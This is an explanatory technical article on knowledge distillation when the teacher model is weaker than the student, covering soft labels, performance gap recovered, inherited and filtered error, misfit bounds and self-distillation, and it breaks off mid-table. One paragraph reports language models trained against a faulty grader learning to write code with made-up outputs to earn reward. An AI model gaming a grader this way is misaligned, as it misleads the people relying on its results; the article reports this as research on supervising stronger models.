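# When a less capable teacher model improves or degrades a stronger student

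## What makes a teacher weaker than its student, and what counts as improvement?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is mostly used for compression, in which a large, accurate teacher trains a small student that can replace it and needs less computation to run. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), which reports a typical case on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a small one made 146, but the small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

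Teachers can be less capable than their students. Lu and Liu (2026) point out in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that a company training its largest model yet often has only smaller or older models to teach it. People who check a very capable model's work may also be less capable than the model. A student with a weaker teacher sometimes becomes better than the teacher, and sometimes copies the teacher's mistakes or loses skills it had.

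### Soft labels and the distillation loss

A classifier might sort photographs into cars, garbage trucks and carrots. The ordinary training label for a photograph of a BMW is 1 for car and 0 for the other two. A teacher instead gives each class a probability, for example 0.90 for car, 0.09 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot. This set of probabilities is called a soft label. It indicates the correct class and also that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

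Those small numbers can carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues, who gave the BMW example, removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the teacher's soft labels for the other digits, some of which look a little like a 3. It still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, once the researchers had corrected its tendency to predict 3 too rarely.

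Suppose the student currently outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for the BMW. Training needs a number for how wrong that is, and distillation uses two. The data loss compares the student with the correct answer: it is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right class, here −ln 0.70 = 0.36. The KL divergence compares the student with the teacher. For each class, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, and then it adds up the results:

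KL(teacher, student) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.70) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.20) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.13

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Order matters (swapping teacher and student gives 0.21). A mixing weight, alpha or α, then combines the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × data loss + α × KL(teacher, student)

The student learns only from the correct answers at α = 0 and only from the teacher at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the student's loss on the BMW is 0.24.

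Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, showed that this amounts to training on a single blended label, (1 − α) × correct label + α × soft label. (The equivalence holds at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a divisor on the network's raw scores, and a higher one flattens the probabilities.) The blended label makes it easy to see what a bad teacher does. Suppose the teacher mistakes the BMW for a garbage truck and outputs 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The student then trains towards these targets:

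| α | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Up to an α of about 0.77, the teacher's mistake only softens a correct label. Beyond that the label itself is wrong.

Language models fit the same scheme. Their classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every position in a text is a classification problem whose correct answer is the next token. Lu and Liu use a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each soft label is a list of 128,256 probabilities. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average data loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

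### How a teacher can be weaker

A teacher is weak if it does worse on the task than the student can. A teacher can be weaker for several reasons, and different groups of researchers have studied different ones.

A teacher may be weaker because it is smaller than its student. Yuan and colleagues reversed the usual direction of distillation by having a smaller network teach a larger one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The teacher had 68.38% accuracy, and the student's accuracy rose from 75.87% when trained alone to 77.28% when taught. Small teachers are also the standard choice in research on weak-to-strong generalization, which is how well a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. This research began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023).

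A teacher can also be weaker because it has had less training. In an extreme case that Yuan and colleagues tried, again on CIFAR-100, the teacher had made only one pass through the images and was right 15.48% of the time, but it still raised a student's accuracy from 68.38% to 70.65%. Work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, varies size and training together because they trade off against each other. One of Lu and Liu's teachers has 8 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as their main student, but it was the weaker model after only 10 billion tokens of training. Its perplexity was 12.8, while the student reached 12.2 without any teacher (lower is better).

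Studies disagree somewhat on whether the cause of a teacher's weakness matters. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Lu and Liu found much the same on text like the training data, but on other kinds of text, some smaller teachers helped more than larger teachers with a lower loss. I think the teacher's loss may sometimes be a sufficient guide, but it is clearly an incomplete one when the test text differs from the training data.

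A teacher can also be the student's equal, with the same architecture and the same amount of training. Self-distillation uses teachers like this. Its best-known case is the born-again network, a student with its teacher's architecture that trains from scratch on the teacher's outputs. Calling such a teacher "weak" is a slight stretch, since it is as good as the student would have been alone. The student can still improve by learning from it. When Lu and Liu paired two models that differed only in their random seed, the student's perplexity improved by 1.0%.

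The remaining kind of teacher is simpler than the student but better informed. For example, a small diagnostic model might have a laboratory result during training that won't be available at the bedside. Teachers like this are studied in research on learning with privileged information. In a recent variant, a language model with the answer in its prompt teaches a copy of itself that doesn't have the answer. Such a teacher may outscore the student with the extra information, but without it would do only as well as the student or worse.

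### Three comparisons

"The student improved" can mean that it beats its teacher, that it beats the same student trained without the teacher, or that it comes close to (or passes) a student trained on clean labels, meaning correct answers from a trusted source. People often treat these definitions as the same, but a student can meet one and fail another.

Busbridge and colleagues use separate symbols for the teacher's loss, the distilled student's loss and the loss of the same student trained without a teacher. In their experiments, which use α = 1, students larger than their teachers could beat them given enough compute. But a student with 1.82 billion parameters beat its own no-teacher baseline only when its teacher had the largest of four training budgets. Many students beat their teachers but still had a higher loss than they would have had without a teacher.

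Lu and Liu's weakest teacher has 0.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training, while its student has 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens.

| Teacher and student | Teacher alone | Student with teacher | Same student without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, barely trained teacher (accuracy, higher is better) | 15.48% | 70.65% | 68.38% |
| Lu and Liu, weakest teacher, α = 0.2 (perplexity, lower is better) | 21.2 | 12.52 | 12.2 |
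| Lu and Liu, weakest teacher, α = 1 (perplexity, lower is better) | 21.2 | about 20.5 | 12.2 |

The student beats its teacher in every row, but only Yuan and colleagues' student benefited from having a teacher. At α = 1, perplexity is 68.7% worse than with no teacher.

In these experiments, the student without a teacher trains on clean labels, so two of the three comparisons are the same. They differ in weak-to-strong research, where the student gets only the teacher's labels and the fair no-teacher baseline is the pretrained model with a good prompt. That baseline can be high. Burns and colleagues found that on many tasks, giving their largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them further.

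A test on the taught task can also miss damage to the student's other abilities. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues against distilling directly from weaker models, on the grounds that this pulls the student towards their level and degrades general ability it already had.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues' measure of success, the performance gap recovered or PGR, places the weakly taught student on a scale between its teacher and a clean-label student:

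PGR = (weakly taught student − teacher) / (clean-label student − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student it taught 72%, and the same student model trained on clean labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the clean-label model, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's labels worked as well as clean ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher, and above 1 if it beats the clean-label model.

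PGR leaves out the no-teacher baseline. If the student in this example would have scored 75% from a prompt alone, the teacher lowered its score by three points, yet the PGR is still 0.6. The same problem appears when the formula is applied to Lu and Liu's weakest teacher (the α = 0.2 row), which harmed the student but gets a PGR of about 0.96. Their experiment is not weak-to-strong, though, because the student also had clean labels.

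The PGR is also sensitive to small changes when the teacher and the clean-label student have similar scores. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-point change in the score of the student trained on the teacher's labels moves the PGR by 0.5. A PGR also applies only to the models and task it was measured on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a method, found by AI agents, that reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat data and 0.47 on coding with the same two small models, but produced no statistically significant gain on a production model.

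Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, devised PGR for research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers steer models partly by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. When a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its raters are in the position of a weak teacher. The experiments use a small model in place of the human raters.

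"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why using a small model in place of a human supervisor may make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which makes human errors easy to copy, whereas today's strong models have had no such practice at imitating small ones. Today's models have also seen human-level answers to many of the test tasks during pretraining. In addition, PGR can't be measured on tasks where people cannot judge the answers, because it requires clean labels.

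### Inductive bias and blind spots

Suppose every garbage truck in a set of training photographs is green and no car is. The rules "green vehicles are garbage trucks" and "vehicles with a hopper at the back are garbage trucks" fit those photographs equally well. Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the training procedure. These are all part of its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

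One possible source of a student's advantage over its teacher is a better inductive bias. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories by the advantage they assume: more capacity, heavier or different regularization (pressure against overly complicated solutions), or training that stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper then removes these advantages in a simple linear model. The student can still retain more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse, depending on how many examples the teacher labels.

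Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels regularize the student even when they carry little information about which classes resemble each other. They use this to explain why the teacher with 15.48% accuracy still improved its student. If the teacher assigns equal probability to every class, the loss becomes label smoothing, a standard regularization technique.

A teacher that has learned the green rule labels every green car as a garbage truck. Green cars are its blind spot, a kind of case on which a teacher is systematically wrong or provides no useful signal. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that such biases are common in practice, both in weak teachers and in the unlabelled data they label, and that they often correlate with demographic groups or how the data was collected.

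A teacher's accuracy does not show whether it has a blind spot. If 10% of photographs show green cars, a teacher that gets only those wrong scores 90%, as does one that errs at random on 10% of all photographs. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while the green-car errors form a rule that a capable student can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for linear students trained with squared loss. In that setting, the part of the teachers' error that matters is the part that survives the student's learning process. Knowing the size and overlap of the teachers' raw errors can leave every feasible level of student error possible.

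## Which of a teacher's errors does the student copy?

We can calculate exactly which errors some simple students will copy. Suppose a taxi fare is 6 plus 2 per kilometre, so trips of 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilometres cost 10, 14, 18 and 22. A student that can only represent straight lines learns the fares from a teacher's labels. An uneven teacher gives 11, 13, 17 and 23, which is 1 too high at both ends and 1 too low in the middle. An overcharging teacher gives 11, 15, 19 and 23, which is 1 too high everywhere.

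Both teachers have a mean squared error of 1, but only the overcharging teacher passes its error on to its student. The straight line that best fits the uneven labels is exactly 6 plus 2 per kilometre, so the student trained on them gets every fare right. The best line through the overcharging teacher's labels is 7 plus 2 per kilometre, so that student charges 1 too much on every fare.

### Inherited and filtered error

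The same calculation works for any student that fits its labels by least squares, provided that it can represent all sums and multiples of the functions it can represent. Straight lines meet this condition, as do neural networks in which only the last, linear layer is trainable. Such a student projects the labels onto the set of functions it can represent, meaning that it learns the function in that set with the smallest mean squared difference from the labels.

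Write f for the true answers and e for the teacher's error, so that the labels are f + e. Let P stand for the part of something that the student can represent, and Q for the part it cannot. The overcharging teacher's error is all Pe and the uneven teacher's error is all Qe. Finally, let |e|² be the mean of the squared error over all inputs, which is the teacher's risk. The student's risk then follows in four steps:

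1. A student that trains on f + e outputs Pf + Pe.
2. The truth is Pf + Qf, so the student's error is Pe − Qf.
3. Anything the student can represent is at right angles to anything left over after projection, so the squares add as in Pythagoras' theorem. The student's risk is |Pe|² + |Qf|².
4. On clean labels e is zero, which leaves only |Qf|². Call this clean-label risk A.

The result is:

student's risk = A + |Pe|²

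The teacher's own risk is |Pe|² + |Qe|², again by Pythagoras. Subtracting the student's risk gives the student's gain over its teacher:

gain = |Qe|² − A

Li and Cai prove both formulas. Pe is the inherited error, and Qe is the filtered error, which the student does not copy. The student adds its own error, A, because it cannot fully represent the truth, so it beats its teacher only if the filtered error is larger than A.

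Suppose a teacher's risk of 5 is the sum of two errors, one of 4 and one of 1, and the student can represent only one of them.

| Clean-label risk A | Large error is | Student's risk | Gain over teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | filtered | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | inherited | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 2 | filtered | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | inherited | 2 + 4 = 6 | −1 | −0.33 |

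The rows with A = 2 use Li and Cai's numbers. The student in the last row ends up worse than its teacher, although with clean labels its error would have been 2, compared with the teacher's 5. The PGR column applies the formula from the previous section to squared error. When A is zero, PGR equals the share of the teacher's error that the student filters out.

### Misfit

Computing Pe and Qe requires the true answers. The misfit, which is the distance between the trained student's outputs and the teacher's labels, is easy to measure without them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit.

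For a student that projects, this follows from the formulas above. The part of the labels that the student fails to fit is Qf + Qe. If the student can represent the truth, Qf and A are both zero, so the misfit and the gain are both |Qe|². For the uneven taxi teacher, for example, both are 1.

Charikar and colleagues' theorem also covers students whose possible outputs form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outputs is also a possible output. The student ends up at the point in this set closest to the teacher's labels, and the truth is another point in the set. In the triangle formed by the student, the teacher and the truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the teacher. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared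 distances, so the gain is at least the misfit.

The theorem assumes squared loss, a convex set, a truth that the student can represent exactly, and enough data to find the best fit. Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student comes closer to representing the truth and as the sample grows.

In experiments on synthetic data, gain and misfit were almost equal. Tests of the theory on molecules used a pretrained chemistry model as the student and much smaller models as teachers. The match in these tests was good but not perfect. When the task was to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the students' errors were between 1.07 and 1.24, which is 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple theorem allows.

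A large misfit can also be a bad sign. Suppose the true fares really were 11, 13, 17 and 23, and the teacher knew them. The straight-line student would miss every fare by 1, so its misfit would again be 1, but its gain would be −1. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their models, so that the better one taught the worse one, misfit likewise matched the student's loss relative to its teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, which left the 8-layer student with worse features than its 2-layer teacher. So misfit is informative only if there is some other reason to think the student can represent the truth.

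Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the theorem to this case in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem that holds for all Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared loss and KL divergence.

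The extension requires the student to minimize KL(student, teacher), whereas ordinary distillation minimizes KL(teacher, student). It also requires the set of possible outputs to be convex, which isn't true of an ordinary classification layer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted mixture of k such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) requires neither a convex set nor a student that can represent the truth, but its bound contains an extra term that can be unfavourable when the set isn't convex.

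Mulgund and Pabbaraju used mixtures of 100 layers on top of frozen models. The teacher was the smallest GPT-2 language model, and the students were three larger versions. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher on four text datasets, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the inequality failed on real data. The main reason seems to be that the students could not represent the truth, since even those trained on clean labels had a substantial test loss. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured losses against the best student's predictions instead of the true answers, gain and misfit agreed much better.

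If a student is capable enough to represent everything its teacher does, its best fit is a perfect copy of the teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that misfit and gain are then both zero. In this theory, a student benefits from being able to represent the truth but not the teacher's mistakes.

### Random and consistent mistakes

Random mistakes are hard for most students to copy, because nothing about the input predicts them. Suppose a teacher's taxi fare labels are too high or too low at random, by the same amount on average for every trip length. A student that fits a straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so on average it copies 2/n of the squared random error in n labels. That is half of it with four trips but only 0.05% with 4,000, because the high and low errors increasingly cancel. If the teacher instead overcharges by 1 on every trip, the errors don't cancel, and the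 student copies the full overcharge however many trips there are.

The same logic applies to classification. Suppose green cars now make up 20% of the photographs, and compare the green-car teacher from the previous section with a teacher that flips 20% of its labels at random between "car" and "garbage truck". The random teacher still labels about 80% of green cars as cars, so a student that can't predict the flips does best by predicting the most common label, which is correct. The green-car teacher gets most green cars wrong, so a student that predicts its most common label copies the error.

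Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a formula for the random case. If the labels flip at rate η, a rule disagrees with a share of them equal to:

η + (1 − 2η) × the rule's true error

A rule's disagreement with the labels rises with its true error as long as η is below one half, so the most accurate rule still fits the labels best. The table compares the correct rule with a rule that is wrong only about green cars and has a true error of 20%.

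| Rule | Disagrees with randomly flipped labels | Disagrees with the green-car teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 20% | 20% |
| Correct except on green cars | 20% + 0.6 × 20% = 32% | 0% |

Random flips increase the number of labels the student needs. In the bound that Diochnos presents, this number grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped. The student needs 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. More labels don't fix a consistent mistake, and here they only make it clearer that the wrong rule fits the labels better. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly concludes, within its own framework, that plain training on a biased teacher's labels does not converge to the true function.

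In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared the effects of a teacher's own errors and random errors on medical images. Their teacher was a biomedical image model that judged whether patches of lymph-node tissue contained cancer, and it was wrong on 27.2% of them. Some students learned from 50,000 of its labels and up to 1,000 clean ones. Others got the correct labels with 27.2% flipped at random. The teacher's students reached an AUC (the chance that a student scores a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one) of 0.84 to 0.85, while those with random flips reached 0.94 to 0.96. Adding more of the teacher's labels also lowered AUC further. A student with 5,000 clean labels and no teacher had an AUC of 0.970, which fell to 0.954 with 1,000 teacher labels and to 0.874 with 50,000.

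The gap was even larger on a set of skin images, but on chest X-rays the teacher's real errors did slightly less harm than random flips (an AUC of about 0.62 against 0.58 to 0.60). Most of the conditions on the X-rays are rare. If 2% of 5,000 patients have a condition, randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 72 true positives among nearly 1,400 false ones. The teacher's errors did less harm because it could at least tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones. Random errors do less harm than the teacher's only when the student has enough labels to average them out, and 5,000 are too few here.

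Language models show a weaker version of the same contrast. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A score of 50% means no preference for the correct solution. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%, though smaller models showed no preference. When all the errors followed one false rule, no model preferred the correct solutions, and the largest scored 48.8%.

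In a further test on models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the same set of possible wrong answers and changed only how they were chosen for the training data. When the choice followed a pattern the models could learn, the score fell from 5 points above the no-preference line to 7 points below it. The 86-million-parameter model was an exception to the overall result, as it somewhat preferred the truth (55.6%) to a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem.

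Consistent errors are not always harmful, either. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded the answers it accepted as correct. Random grading errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. The same happened when the grader consistently rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the models began writing code with made-up outputs, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero.

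*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the student can't exploit them for reward. This is roughly the reinforcement-learning counterpart of filtered error, since in both cases the damage depends on what the student can learn.

### Neural networks and other students that don't project

The formulas for risk and gain are exact only for squared loss and students that project. Many standard methods are linear but don't project. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks its outputs towards zero to avoid overfitting. Li and Cai show that for such methods the student's risk includes another term, which depends on how the teacher's error lines up with the student's bias. Without this term, the predicted gain can even have the wrong sign.

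In an extreme example of theirs, the student outputs half of whatever label it is given. If the true answer is 1 and the teacher gives that label, the student outputs 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If the teacher wrongly answers 2, the student outputs 1, which is correct. A weak teacher can therefore train the student better than clean labels would if its mistakes happen to cancel the student's. This can't happen with a student that projects.

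The student's settings also have to stay fixed. If a developer chooses a new regularization strength or stopping time for each set of labels, the student is no longer a single linear operation.

Fine-tuning a whole neural network is a bigger departure because the network's internal features change in response to the teacher's labels, so there is no fixed set of functions it can represent and no fixed P or Q. A large network could also represent nearly all of a small teacher's mistakes. If it fitted the labels as closely as it could, it would filter out almost none of those mistakes and barely improve on the teacher. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned entire networks and still found that strong students beat their weak teachers, so something other than limits on what the students could represent must have kept them from copying all those mistakes. The obvious candidates are early stopping, regularization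 and what the students had learned in pretraining.

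## Why can a student beat a teacher of the same size?

Students often end up slightly better than teachers with the same architecture and training examples, and researchers disagree about why. The improvement is puzzling because the student can represent every mistake the teacher makes, so it could copy the teacher perfectly and gain nothing. The shared examples also give it no new information about the task.

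### Born-again networks

The best-known results come from Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. Their procedure is simple:

1. Train a network on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Start a second network with the same architecture and a new random seed, and train it to match the first network's soft labels on the same examples. The original labels can stay in the loss or drop out of it.
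3. Use the second network as the teacher of a third, and so on.
4. Optionally, average the predictions of several generations. A group of networks whose predictions are averaged is called an ensemble.

Furlanello and colleagues applied this to two families of image classifiers, DenseNets and Wide ResNets. Their headline test errors were 3.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 classes, and 15.5% on CIFAR-100. The 15.5% came from a third-generation DenseNet whose original teacher had an error of 17.16%. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent. Three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers, and a teacher had the lowest error, 3.37%.

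On CIFAR-100, all four DenseNet students improved, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and they did better when trained without the original labels than with them. But chance affects these results too. When Furlanello and colleagues retrained the smallest student with another seed, its error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%.

They also ran two control experiments to test which part of a soft label matters. In one, the student trained on ordinary labels, and the teacher's top probability only set how much each example counted. In the other, the student trained on soft labels that kept the top probability in place but shuffled the rest among the other classes. For an image of a BMW, the 0.09 probability of "garbage truck" might be moved to "carrot".

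| CIFAR-100 test error (%) | Teacher | Born-again student | Weighted ordinary labels | Shuffled soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.42 | 17.43 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 17.16 | 16.84 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 17.12 | 16.34 |

The average improvement was 0.99 points with intact soft labels, 0.38 with shuffled ones and 0.11 with weighting alone. So most of the benefit seems to depend on which wrong classes get the probability, but some of it doesn't. The exact split is uncertain because the results vary so much with the seed.

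### Stronger regularization in every round

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) studies models that are weighted sums of fixed functions, trained with a penalty on complicated solutions. Each round of self-distillation multiplies every component of such a model's solution by d/(d + c), where d is the component's strength (an eigenvalue) and c is a positive number that depends on how closely the model has to fit its labels. This shrinks weak components quickly and strong ones only slightly. The shrinkage reduces overfitting at first, but after enough rounds the model underfits, and eventually it outputs zero everywhere.

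A small example with ridge regression shows the same effect. Suppose taxi fares rise by 2 per kilometre, and each recorded fare contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3. A model predicts fares from the distance and the number of suitcases, which has no effect on the fare. Both inputs are measured as differences from their averages, and they are uncorrelated. The squared differences sum to 9 for distance and 1 for suitcases.

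With a ridge penalty of 1, the teacher keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 of the distance effect in its labels and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 of any apparent suitcase effect. A student that trains only on the teacher's predictions (α = 1) keeps 0.9 and 0.5 of what remains. After k rounds, the expected squared error, summed over all trips, is:

error = 36 × (1 − 0.9^(k+1))² + 9 × (0.9^(2k+2) + 0.5^(2k+2))

The first term is the part of the true distance effect that the model has lost, and the second is the noise that it has copied. (The 36 is 9 × 2², and the 9 is the variance of the random errors.)

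| Model | Distance effect kept | Suitcase effect kept | Error from lost signal | Error from copied noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Round 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Round 2 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| Round 3 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Round 4 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Round 5 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 10.4 |

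The first two rounds help, the third starts to hurt, and the fifth student is worse than the original teacher.

Much of this gain is possible without distillation, because the teacher's penalty was too small. A single ridge regression with the best penalty, 3, has an error of 7.9. Two rounds of self-distillation still do slightly better, because they remove more of the useless suitcase effect while losing the same amount of the distance effect.

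Mobahi and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in neural networks. Over more than ten rounds, accuracy on the original training labels kept dropping, while test accuracy rose and then fell. But their networks performed poorly. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (Pham, Cho and colleagues, 2022) points out that one of them improved from 80.5% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10, whereas Pham and Cho's team reached about 95.6% with a smaller network and no distillation. The benefit might therefore have come from correcting bad training. To check, Pham and Cho's team trained strong teachers in 12 settings. The first student still beat its teacher in 11 of them, but by at most 0.3 points.

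### Averaging out label noise

In the taxi example, all of the benefit comes from copying less noise. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) explains the benefit of self-distillation in the same way, which is the regularization explanation with the noise made explicit. A teacher's prediction for one example draws on the labels of similar examples, so it contains less random error than the example's own label. For linear regression, the paper proves that raising α from 0 to 1 reduces the error from noise but increases the error from lost signal.

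Das and Sanghavi also proved that the best α rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1. When α is above 1, the student trains on targets that lie beyond the teacher's predictions, farther from the noisy labels. In the taxi example, one round with α = 1.65 reduces the error to 7.4, which is lower than any number of rounds at α = 1 can achieve. Das and Sanghavi found that values above 1 also worked better on several image datasets after they corrupted 30% or 50% of the labels.

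For classification, they describe a case in which the student is far better than its teacher. Suppose someone has randomly flipped a large share of the labels in a two-class problem. The teacher learns the flipped labels, but with low confidence, because correctly labelled examples of the same class shift its predictions toward the correct label. The student trains on these low-confidence soft labels, and the same effect is now enough to make its predictions correct. For one setting of the regularization, the proof covers flip rates from 37.5% to 46.1%. At 40%, the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student is always right. At much lower flip rates the teacher already makes no mistakes, and at much higher rates the student fails too. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal similarity between all examples of a class, and no similarity between classes.

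*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) continues the theoretical study of self-distillation on noisy data. When Das and Sanghavi trained only the last layer of image classifiers, students with α = 1 did no better than their teachers on uncorrupted labels. But noise can't explain every gain, because born-again networks, which train every layer, improve on CIFAR-100 even though few of its labels are wrong.

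### How much can repeated rounds gain?

Repeated rounds of self-distillation don't have to cause underfitting if each round has its own mixing weight. A weight of 0 ignores the teacher, so an extra round can't make the result worse if the weights are chosen optimally. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) calculates how much extra rounds can improve the result in linear regression.

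They derived the lowest error that any number of rounds can reach. They also proved that r rounds are enough to reach it, where r is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, provided that no two directions are equally strong. The taxi data have two directions, distance and suitcases, and the limit is 7.2. Two rounds reach it with α = −0.71 in the first and 3.11 in the second. (A negative weight pushes the targets away from the teacher's predictions.)

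In the most favourable family of problems, where the true signal lies entirely along one of r directions, the error after r rounds of self-distillation is at most about 1/r of the error of the best ridge regression. With 100 directions, that is nearly a hundredfold reduction. If the signal is spread evenly over all directions, or all directions are equally strong, the best ridge regression does as well as any amount of self-distillation. The proven advantage over a single round is much weaker, because the constant in the bound is so small that it guarantees a benefit only when r is above about 500.

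Pareek and colleagues then tried two rounds on three real datasets. On air-quality measurements, the mean squared error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. Two rounds also helped on a second dataset but not on the third. The air-quality result used mixing weights of −0.9 and −16.2, which is closer to using the teacher's predictions as raw material for a better linear model than to imitating the teacher.

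### Soft labels as label smoothing

Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels work like label smoothing, which spreads some probability equally over all classes. The best evidence for this is an artificial teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, divides the rest equally among the other classes, and flattens the result with a high temperature. It therefore carries no information about which classes resemble each other. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method added on CIFAR-100.

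| Student | Accuracy alone | Self-distillation | Artificial teacher | Ordinary label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38% | +2.58 | +2.50 | +0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34% | +1.89 | +1.75 | +0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 75.87% | +1.23 | +1.49 | +1.39 |

The artificial teacher does about as well as self-distillation for all three networks, so a real teacher isn't needed for much of the benefit on this dataset. But ordinary label smoothing matches self-distillation only for ResNet18, so the two methods aren't equivalent.

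These results are hard to reconcile with the shuffling experiment, in which born-again students lost most of their improvement when shuffling removed the information about similar classes. Shuffling may itself harm the student, because it trains the student to treat a car as similar to some random other class, which equal probabilities don't do.

Regularization could also explain why Yuan and colleagues' weak teachers helped their students. On three image datasets, weaker networks improved stronger ones in all 17 pairs, by 0.15 to 1.48 points. The barely trained teacher, with 15.48% accuracy, raised its student's accuracy by 2.27 points, almost as much as the 2.67 points gained from a fully trained version of the same network.

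In experiments by Furlanello and colleagues, weaker teachers did not always improve the student. A DenseNet that had an error rate of 17.69% when trained without a teacher learned from four Wide ResNets, all of which had higher error rates.

| Teacher's error (%) | DenseNet student's error (%) |
|---|---|
| 30.05 | 24.93 |
| 25.32 | 18.49 |
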